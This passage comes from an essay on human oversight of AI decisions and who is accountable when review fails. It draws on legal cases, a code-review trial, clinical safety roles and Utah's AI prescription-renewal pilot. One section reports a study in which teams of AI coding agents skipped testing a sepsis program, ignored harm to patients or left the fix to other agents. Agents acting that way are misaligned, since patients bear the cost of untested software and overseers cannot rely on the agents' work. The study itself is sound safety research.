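A reviewer with enough authority can also fail to review outputs meaningfully. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* examined employers that used automated recruitment tools. Most said that the tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making the decisions in practice. In one case, the software rated candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager could see everyone's answers and had been trained to review all the scores, but concentrated on the greens and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that the rejections of red-rated candidates were solely automated.

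A green candidate and a red one can therefore go through the same process on the same day, but only the green one gets a reviewer. An employer that checked whether its managers were reading applications might be reassured by how carefully they read the green ones and not notice that no one had reviewed the red ones.

UK law doesn't ban employers from operating without a reviewer. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a legal shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards. An employer can involve a person in every decision, or accept that its decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. One safeguard, according to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, is that people can ask for a human to review a decision after the software has made it. A firm that openly has no reviewer but offers this later review may be on safer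 legal ground than one that relies on a manager to glance at each decision.

A company gains little under the AI Act by saying that a person is involved, since its system remains high-risk. Under data protection law, the same claim can exempt the company from the rules on automated decisions, so regulators have good reason to question the claim.

The ICO's guidance was still a draft in August 2026. In *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects a more powerful code to follow that courts would have to take into account in relevant cases.

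### The Air Canada chatbot

The best-known case about an organisation's AI involved a chatbot that no law required anyone to oversee. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt consulted the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight after a grandmother's death. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) records that the chatbot suggested Moffatt could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare retroactively. Air Canada's employees later said this was not allowed.

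According to Business Law Today, the airline admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. But it refused the refund. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes, and won.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. Lerners' *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* explains that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, negligently gave inaccurate information, and caused a loss because Moffatt relied on it. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

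Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2024). The separate-entity wording was Rivers's description of what the argument implied, though news reports often attribute it to the airline.

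The airline also argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. Accepting this argument would have made Moffatt the reviewer, with a duty to check one part of the site against another. Rivers rejected that as unreasonable.

Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. Neither the ruling nor the airline's defence relied on the lack of a reviewer. A company might take reasonable care without having someone read each answer before a customer does. It could test the chatbot every week on the 50 most common questions about fares, or have it send customers to the policy page instead of summarising it. Air Canada would have been responsible for the mistake even if nobody inside the company could say whose job it had been to prevent it.

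The decision is a limited guide to other cases, because a small-claims tribunal does not bind other courts and Moffatt's loss was easy to calculate. The reasoning would probably still worry the letting agency whose chatbot gave a tenant the wrong notice period. The agency could not tell the tenant to complain to the software company, though it might try to recover the money from that company afterwards.

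### Lawyers who file invented citations

Courts have been tougher on lawyers because court rules already make someone responsible for what a document says. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into it.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim, and it supplied court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing. LoDuca had worked with Schwartz for decades and trusted his research, so he did not look up the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He did not object to lawyers using AI, but held that they must make sure their filings are accurate. He also found bad faith, largely because the lawyers stood by the cases after the court questioned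 them.

The High Court in London dealt with two such matters together in June 2025, *Ayinde v Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In *Ayinde*, a junior barrister had cited five nonexistent cases and denied knowingly using AI. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor had relied on research that the client had done with AI, and 18 of the cases cited did not exist. The court referred the barrister and the solicitors in both matters to their regulators. It also warned the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent this, and said that courts would in future ask whether they had.

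A month later, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama sanctioned three lawyers at one firm after one of them added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them. She publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. The other two had not used ChatGPT, but one had drafted and filed the motions, and the other was the head of the practice group, whose name was on them. She did not sanction the firm, which had policies on AI and had responded thoroughly once it found out.

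In all these cases the fault was the failure to review, and neither trusting a colleague nor blaming the software was a defence. The two newspapers that ran "Heat Index" had no comparable rule. If an editor had been required to check and sign each page, the Sun-Times could not have sent the supplement to print unless someone had read it or falsely certified that they had.

The Alabama firm's AI policy also reinforced an existing duty to check citations, but there was no such duty for the AI bans at King Features and the Inquirer to reinforce.

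### The organisation, the professional or the provider

One reason to hold the organisation liable is that it chose the software, the staffing and the pace of work. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that regulators often add people to algorithmic systems carelessly, in ways that set them up to fail. One common mistake is to add a human to supply an ability that lawmakers worry an algorithm lacks, without considering how the two will work together. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". When they wrote, more than 40 US government policies required some human oversight or involvement. Crootof and colleagues want policymakers to regulate the whole arrangement of people and software instead, and use the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act as an example of what to avoid.

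Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* suggests testing such an arrangement by asking who would review the additional decisions if use of the system grew a hundredfold. If the insurer's 400 letters a day became 40,000, it would need 100 clerks just to keep giving each letter a minute. The decision to hire the other 99 belongs to the insurer, not the original clerk, which is a good reason for the insurer to answer for the harm if it doesn't hire them.

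The weakness of this position is that an organisation may prefer paying for mistakes to preventing them. The $812 that Air Canada paid would pay a reviewer for about a week. Unless many customers claim or a regulator adds a large fine, leaving the chatbot's answers unreviewed may be cheapest.

A professional who can lose their licence has a stronger reason to check. A signature also lets other people rely on a document, which a judge has to do because no court could look up every citation. This works for lawyers because anyone with access to a legal database can confirm in a few minutes that a case exists, and a lawyer who runs out of time can leave the citation out. Applying the same rule to the insurance clerk would be unfair. A medical director who had 1.2 seconds per claim is a harder case, because the director was a doctor and could have refused to sign, though refusing might have meant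 losing the job.

The provider is often the only party that can correct a fault for every user. If a drafting tool regularly confuses two drugs with similar names, each hospital that uses it has to discover the problem separately, while the tool's maker could fix it once. But providers tend to write contracts that put the risk on the customer, as the makers of coding tools do.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive limits how far they can do that. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so people harmed by a defective AI system can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract. Its liability also isn't reduced when someone else's failure contributed to the harm, so an injured patient's claim against the manufacturer would not shrink because a hospital failed to review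 the tool's output. But the directive covers only injury, damage to property and lost data, so a passenger who missed out on a cheaper fare could not claim under it.

Holding ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, responsible for the brief in *Mata* would be harder to justify. Lawyers could already have learned in 2023 that chatbots invent things, and OpenAI could not see that one was about to file the answer unread. Each party should answer for what it could have changed: the provider for defects and misleading claims about the product, the organisation for the time and authority it gives reviewers, and the professional for what they sign when they have enough time and authority to review it. In practice, the party that is easiest to find may end up answering for all of the harm.

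### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the person who takes the blame similarly protects the system and the company behind it.

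One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. Public accounts focused on the serious mistakes the pilots then made. Elish emphasized the role of the automation, which had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

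The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car shows how hard it can be to judge such cases. An Uber test car hit a woman in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone. US investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also faulted Uber's safety procedures and poor supervision of drivers. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. The driver could have braked, and so had more control than Elish's concept assumes, but Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that hardly ever needed help.

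Giving a named reviewer the duty without the means to carry it out sets that person up to take the blame, as a crumple zone. If something goes wrong at the insurer, its records will show that the clerk approved the letter, but not that the clerk had only a minute to review it and no file to check it against.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how responsible people in such a position feel. They asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten short videos. In each video, the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and the participant had seven seconds to choose among six actions. An AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six options and others with four, two or one. In the last video, every option led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure. The participants then rated how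 responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

People with one option felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause it and understood less about it. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The number of options did not significantly affect how responsible participants thought the developer was.

In the first nine videos, the AI always left the right answer available, so people with one option, who had no real choice, crashed less. Those with two or four options did no better than those with six. Designers may therefore be unable to build one interface that gives an organisation both safe results and a person who feels responsible.

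Since two options were enough to make people feel responsible, an unscrupulous company could add a second button that does nothing useful. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and argue that they should not satisfy the AI Act. Their own experiment included a similar option. Participants could reject every action, although that would not have saved the drone, and they did so less than 2% of the time.

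The experiment tested only half of Elish's idea, because a crumple zone depends on whom other people blame, and Faas and colleagues asked the overseers about their own responsibility. A clerk may feel no responsibility for a refusal letter and still lose their job over it. The participants were not trained overseers, and nothing real was at stake. Faas and colleagues also didn't ask them how responsible the company that deployed the drone was, which matters because the deployer would normally decide how many buttons the overseer gets.

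### Whether anyone is responsible at all

Matthias's responsibility gap is the opposite outcome, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. Several philosophers deny that such a gap exists. In 2015 Deborah Johnson argued that whether anyone is responsible for such machines depends on the arrangements people make as they develop and adopt them, so a gap would result from human choices, not from the technology. Daniel Tigard's 2021 article *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects the gap more bluntly.

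Giubilini, writing about medicine in *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, points out that "trust" and "responsibility" describe relationships between people. He suggests that the debate about responsibility gaps reveals what doctors already owed their patients before AI. This shifts attention away from the machine, but it does not by itself show that every harm results from somebody's choice. One could agree with Giubilini about doctors' duties and still think that no doctor is to blame for some of the harm patients suffer.

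The usual way to hold someone responsible for a harm they couldn't control at the time is to trace it to an earlier decision they made. A drunk driver may be unable to react when a child steps into the road, but is still responsible because they chose to drink and then drive. Similarly, a manager who gives one reviewer 300 code changes a day can be responsible for a failure even if the manager didn't know which change would fail or why.

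Matthias's argument is therefore much weaker when nobody created the role of reviewer. The letting agency's manager could easily have predicted that the chatbot would sometimes be wrong. Because the system was unpredictable, the manager had a reason to ask the software company who was checking its answers, and could have done so.

Looking for an earlier decision doesn't always identify someone to blame. In the planning office, review lapsed because of a retirement, an incomplete job description and a software update, and perhaps no one involved in one of these knew about the other two. This is Thompson's problem of many hands, and it would be just as hard if a junior clerk, rather than an AI system, had written the summaries.

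The council can still answer to the residents, even if no individual deserves blame. Rivers never identified a negligent employee at Air Canada, and employers have long been legally liable for their staff's mistakes, even when the employers were not personally at fault. Somebody at the council would have to explain why councillors never received an accurate account of residents' objections, and decide who reads the summaries from now on.

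Matthias's responsibility gap remains plausible where even a well-equipped reviewer can't judge an output. An AI system might detect signs of disease that no radiologist can see in a scan. Assigning another radiologist would not help, and blaming the first would be unfair. Somebody at the hospital still decided to rely on results that its staff could not check, and Johnson would start with that decision when assigning responsibility. Matthias could reply that more patients might die without the system than from its mistakes, which makes it hard to call the decision wrong.

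The letting agency has no such excuse, because anyone who knew the notice period could have checked the chatbot's answer.

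## Does naming one responsible person restore review?

If the letting agency made one employee responsible for checking what its chatbot tells tenants, everyone would know whose job it was, but that employee might still not do the checks. Marco Buscaglia knew that checking the "Heat Index" reading list was his job, and he didn't look up the books.

### Meta's experiment with code reviewers

An engineer at Meta can send a code change for review to one colleague or to a whole team. Sending it to a team is convenient when the engineer doesn't know who would review it best, but each member can assume that somebody else will read it. In spring 2023, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues tested a remedy with 12,500 engineers, split evenly into two groups (*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, 2023). When an engineer in one group asked only a team for a review, software added one person, picked at random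 from the three it rated most suitable. In the other group, the request went only to the team.

Adding an individual reviewer cut the time in review by 11.6%, far more than chance would plausibly explain. Meta counts only the time when a change is waiting for a reviewer or under review, so ten hours in review would become about eight hours and 50 minutes. The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly between the groups, which suggests that the named people weren't rushing. One developer worried that these reviewers would neglect their other reviews, but the researchers found no significant slowdown in changes that already had an individual reviewer. Meta then adopted the practice for every change sent only to a team.

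This is good evidence that naming someone gets a shared check done sooner, since it comes from a randomised trial of people doing their normal jobs. It doesn't show that naming someone makes the check better, because Rigby and colleagues did not count the defects reviewers found. Viewing time is a poor substitute for that count, as the circuit board experiment showed.

Code review at Meta also gives engineers a reason to chase reviewers, because a change can't go into the product until a reviewer accepts it. Nobody chases the museum's curators, because a label goes up unless one of them objects. Naming one curator might therefore make a bigger difference than naming a reviewer did at Meta, since it could produce a review that would otherwise never happen. This is a guess, because the trial covered only ordinary code review.

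The software also chose reviewers mainly by how long they had spent looking at the author's recent changes and how many reviews they had been assigned, so the trial tested naming a suitable person rather than just anyone. In an earlier trial, the same researchers moved less busy colleagues to the top of the list of suggested reviewers. Code authors then picked the top name for about 20% of changes instead of 30%, apparently because some of those colleagues didn't know the code. An organisation that assigns reviews to whoever is least busy may therefore benefit less than Meta did.

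### A safety lead in a team of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with AI agents instead of people. It gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine, with a project manager and eight coders all running on the same Claude model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between catching more cases and saving money.

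The teams tended to make worse choices for the patients than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only one point with Sonnet 4.6 and five with Opus 4.1.

To find out whether diffusion of responsibility explained this, the researchers had another AI model read the agents' transcripts. For each run, it recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on patient data, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether they then tried to fix the problem, left it to another agent, explained it away or ignored it. Agents in the Mythos Preview teams were less likely than a single agent to test the program, notice harm or fix it. The model reading the transcripts had to support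 its findings with quotations, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased those findings.

The researchers then tried several ways of organising the team. The table shows how many more percentage points of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, after adjusting for the model. The last column shows how much of that gain remained after they also adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

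| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders and also had to make sure the finished program met the safety goal. Most of the lead's benefit disappears in the last column, which suggests that the lead helped by getting the program tested and fixed. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, hardly changed how often agents ran tests. It seems to have made each coder more cautious about its own part.

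The gain from the group chat could be due to chance, and the chat noticeably helped only two of the models. A chat gives agents somewhere to raise concerns, but none of them has to look for problems. The researchers also tried having coders review each other's work, pairing each coder with a separate reviewer, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap either, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

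Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety did not close the gap, and neither did making the manager responsible, even though the manager was a single, identified agent. The manager only had to decide what to do if a coder reported a concern, and it couldn't edit the code. The safety lead, by contrast, had to make sure the whole program was safe and could change any file. On this evidence, putting one agent in charge is not enough unless it also has a duty to look for problems and the power to fix them.

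The results were less clear on other jobs. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, having both a lead and a document again worked best, but diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The scoring also rewards caution. A program that treats every patient for sepsis catches every case, so the highest-scoring program isn't necessarily the one a hospital would want. All five models came from Anthropic, which supported the research and employs two of the researchers.

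It is hard to say how far this applies to people. Srinivasan and colleagues note that agents may stick to their own part of a job because they are trained to follow instructions closely. A human coder may instead leave a fault alone because they think a colleague has reported it or because they don't want to be blamed for it. A person appointed safety lead might also be too busy with other work to test anything, unlike an agent. No one can hold an agent accountable, so a company that appoints one as safety lead still has to decide which person is accountable for the result. The experiment is best treated as a suggestion to try giving one member of a human team responsibility for the whole product and permission to change any part of it.

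### A safety officer and a reporter

England's health service already requires a named person to be responsible for the safety of its software. Under two national standards, both the manufacturer of a health IT system and the organisation that uses it must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who knows about risk management. The officer oversees a log of the ways the system could harm patients and a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use.

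An officer who finds the argument unconvincing can refuse to approve it, which ought to stop the system from going live. But senior managers authorise the launch and accept any remaining risk on the organisation's behalf. The officer's power to switch off a running system depends largely on local arrangements. The officer also doesn't read the system's outputs, so if an AI tool drafts a letter with the wrong dose, only the clinician about to send it can stop it.

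Ngwu (2026), in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, proposes a stronger version of the role for AI that interprets heart tests. Each tool would have a named clinical owner, and the hospital would decide in advance who can restrict, pause or withdraw it and when. If the tool flags a patient's heart trace, the result would go to the clinician who ordered the test or to a designated team. A hospital would have to delay the launch if it was unclear who would receive the results. This is one surgeon's proposal, and nobody has tested it. But it assigns reviewing results and monitoring the tool to different people, which the hospitals in Owens and colleagues' interviews had mostly failed to do.

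*I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes how VG, Norway's largest newspaper, has a person check every output of its AI system. VG publishes about 200 articles a day, and an AI model proposes the headline, search terms and similar details for each. A second model screens these proposals, and in October it rejected roughly one in six across all newsrooms using the system. The journalist then checks the remaining proposals, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. They can reject a bad headline before readers see it, but they can't withdraw the system from the newsroom.

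Checking each of VG's 200 daily articles for two minutes would take one person almost seven hours. VG avoids this by dividing the checks among its journalists.

At Bergens Tidende, a regional daily with the same owner, reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, and AI writes a summary of each. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that the reporter takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check the summary, and an editor takes another minute or two. Writing it without AI takes the reporter three to five minutes. At the upper end of those estimates, the two checks together take about as long as writing the summary, although an editor would presumably read a reporter's summary too.

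Vold thinks about one summary in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missing point, and that the AI almost never invents anything. But someone at the paper's parent company told Trattner that inventions are "surprisingly common" in AI-written material generally. Summarising a finished story may be an easy task for AI. The summaries are also easy to check, because the reporter already knows the story. The insurance clerk's 400 letters are hard to check, because the clerk doesn't have the claim files.

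None of these times were measured, and Trattner discloses that the newspaper and its owner help fund the research centre he directs. The arrangement would also be harder to copy where AI does more of the work. Bergens Tidende doesn't currently let AI write its stories, and if it did, no reporter would know the material well enough to check a summary in seconds.

### Owning a batch and reading a sample

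Some reviewers know the material but don't have time to read everything, like the one who receives 300 code changes a day and can read only 32. One option Romanchuk and Bondar leave to organisations is to make somebody responsible for a whole batch. That person could read 32 changes chosen at random and use them to decide whether to release all 300.

How well this works depends on how many changes have the fault. If *k* of the 300 are faulty, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

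1 − C(300 − *k*, 32) / C(300, 32)

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* items from *n*.

| Faulty changes among the 300 | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 30 | 97% |

Sampling is therefore a good way to find mistakes that the AI keeps making, but the owner will probably miss a disastrous one-off mistake, such as a change that deletes the customer database. Even a fault that affects one change every day would take more than nine days on average to turn up in the sample.

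These figures hold only if the owner recognises every fault they read. If they notice only 80% of them, the chance of catching at least one of 15 falls from 82% to about 74%. The sample also has to be random. An owner who always reads the first 32 changes of the morning could miss a fault that affects only changes submitted at night.

The owner needs the power to hold the batch until they have read the sample. If they find one of the 15 faulty changes, they can keep all 300 back and look for the other 14. Without that power, they can only ask for repairs after the changes have reached customers, and may take the blame for faults they couldn't stop. An owner can hold back code, or refusal letters that go out in the evening post, but not a chatbot's answers, because the customer is waiting for them. A chatbot's owner can only read past conversations and correct the system for the next customer.

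With sampling, the organisation also cannot honestly record all 300 changes as reviewed. The owner has reviewed 32 and is monitoring the system that produced the other 268.

A sensible owner would read all of the most dangerous changes, such as those that touch customers' payments, and sample the rest. But somebody has to recognise the dangerous changes first, and they can misjudge them, as someone at the ferry company might with a simple fix to its timetable.

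### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing whether AI can eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor reviewing each one first. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began a pilot there covering 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

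A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the prescription against a national database of dispensed medicines and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. If everything fits its guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

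Doctors' involvement shrinks in three phases, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal after it has gone.
- After that, doctors review a sample of 5–10% each month.

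In the last phase, most renewals will have no reviewer. If 15 renewals in a month shared a fault, a 5% sample would have about a 54% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample about 79%. Patients and pharmacists can still ask for a doctor at any point, but a patient may not know anything is wrong.

### What has to happen before the doctors step back

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. Some of the measures, such as customer satisfaction and the time a renewal takes, have little to do with safety. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it moves to the next phase. The state can also cancel the pilot at any time. But an outsider can't tell whether 95% or 99% agreement would be enough.

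Even if doctors found no serious errors in the first phase's 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,250 renewals without a serious error, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%. With 10,000 renewals a month, that could still mean about 24 serious errors monthly.

The 250 patients also average little more than one per drug, so some drugs could reach the second phase without a doctor having reviewed a single renewal. Fortune (2026) and IT Brief UK both report a stricter rule, under which doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medication. That rule would provide much better evidence, but the agreement doesn't contain it.

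The early results were encouraging. TechTarget reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor, and that the doctors who reviewed its recommendations mostly agreed with them. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and the known disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk".

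However, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own doctors. If those doctors saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, some of their agreement may be deference. The state has started an independent review, which could avoid this problem if doctors decide each case without seeing the AI's answer.

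Doctronic also says that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. That figure is for treatment plans in a study of 500 urgent care consultations, where the AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Renewing a long-term prescription is a different task, so the study is weak evidence for ending review of renewals.

### Who carries the liability

Under the agreement, patients can still sue Doctronic, and the company is fully responsible for monitoring its system. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that covers the AI, and a co-founder told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk".

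The company's public terms of service, however, stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). They also capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Such terms make an insurance policy worth less to an injured patient who has accepted them. The Office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

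Under the agreement, the state's licensing division also won't discipline a Doctronic doctor who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and doesn't deal directly with the patient. This is fairer than punishing doctors for decisions they didn't make, but it means a prescription can carry the name of a doctor who hasn't reviewed it. A pharmacist could take the name as a sign that the doctor had reviewed it, so the agreement requires Doctronic to tell pharmacists that the renewal came from an AI system.

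### The medical board's objections

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board argued that renewing a prescription is a medical decision because a doctor has to consider whether the dose is still right and the drug still works. It also argued that patients who keep renewing without an assessment can stay on the wrong treatment for years.

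The state refused the next day, saying a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer to the board's worry about patients in April, but it doesn't address the third phase, when the state plans to end that review.

The *Policy Memorandum* gives a better answer, arguing that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board suggests because a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little attention to recent tests. Pharmacists in most states can already give some emergency refills using only their dispensing records. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and patients who run out of medicine can be seriously harmed. An imperfect AI can still be worth using if the alternative to an unreviewed renewal is six weeks without blood pressure tablets.

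The memorandum also concedes the critics' strongest point, that the AI can see which drugs a patient has collected but not necessarily their test results, which matter most in long-term illness. The Office chose to encourage, but not require, patients to share their medical records or have a free video appointment, partly because the pilot excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it also recommended that patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the approved list, have a recent blood test on file, and that flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, be removed from the list. The original list was evidently less cautious than it needed to be for that reasoning to hold.

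A patient's own doctor may not find out about the renewal either. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic sends the information to the prescription database but leaves it to patients to tell their doctors. If a doctor was waiting for the patient to request a refill so they could arrange a blood test first, they would lose that opportunity.

### When it is defensible to have no reviewer

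An organisation can defend having no reviewer if it has good evidence that review would prevent little harm, or that waiting for review would cause more harm than it prevented. It still needs someone who can stop the system, and somebody has to compensate the people the system harms. Utah may well be able to produce that evidence for some of its drugs. A repeat prescription for an allergy tablet is low-risk, and the patient will probably notice if it stops working. The case for going without a reviewer is much weaker for a blood thinner, where the first sign of a mistake may be a haemorrhage. The Office recommended that patients on three such drugs answer questions about bleeding before every refill and see a doctor after about 90 days.

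A single rule for 192 drugs is therefore hard to justify. Utah could end advance review for allergy tablets after a few hundred renewals and keep it indefinitely for blood thinners. It could also set the pass marks before seeing the results, so that neither the company nor the state could later accept whatever rate had been achieved.

The letting agency would struggle to meet even the weaker test. It has never measured how often its chatbot is wrong, and a tenant who gets the wrong notice period may not discover the mistake until they have lost money.

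In October 2026, Utah went further and approved an AI system from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) adds that the state approved two other pilots, for prescription refills and for pelvic floor therapy plans. A renewal repeats a choice that a doctor already made for that patient, but the doctor who reviews an AI's first prescription may be the first person to consider whether the patient should take the drug at all.

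## How can an outsider test a claim that a human is in the loop?

A patient in Utah's acne pilot may know that a doctor reviews the AI's prescriptions, but not whether the doctor spent ten minutes or ten seconds on theirs. Regulators, journalists and customers have the same problem when an organisation says a human is in the loop. They need to know which records to ask for and how those records could mislead them. But the first question is whether a reviewer makes much difference.

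### Whether reviewers catch errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and related documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 stressed that staff could use their own judgement, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

A token reviewer is enough to get around the first kind of rule. The second kind depends on people knowing when to overrule an algorithm, and Green cites many studies in which they are bad at it. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as they actually were. The third kind relies on reviewers understanding the algorithm, but in some experiments explanations made people trust an algorithm's wrong answers more.

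Green also argues that these policies can do harm, because the promise of a reviewer makes a faulty system seem safe enough to adopt and gives managers somebody to blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using any algorithm it wouldn't trust without a person frequently overruling it.

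One reply is that a poor reviewer can still be much better than none. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, software that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. An audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The two figures presumably cover different cases, so review may not explain the whole difference. If it did, it would have spared 490 of every 1,000 people a false accusation, and another 440 would still have been falsely accused.

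The best evidence for the reply comes from a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls to investigate. A software fault made the system show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen.

The system marked the riskiest calls for investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Staff investigated 66% of marked calls, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They did better when the displayed score was too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others.

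Staff still followed more than half of the mistaken marks, though some of those calls may have deserved investigation for other reasons. Unlike many reviewers, the staff heard the call, could look up the correct information in the county's records, and had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test which of these advantages mattered most, or whether staff who had always worked with the score would do as well. The researchers suggest that staff might have noticed the fault itself if the tool had displayed the data behind each score.

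A reviewer can also be valuable for reasons other than accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes a person in the loop might serve, including giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the people it affects and taking the blame. Someone who is denied a benefit can ask a caseworker why, and perhaps change the caseworker's mind. Green objects that a right to ask for a person after a decision puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed.

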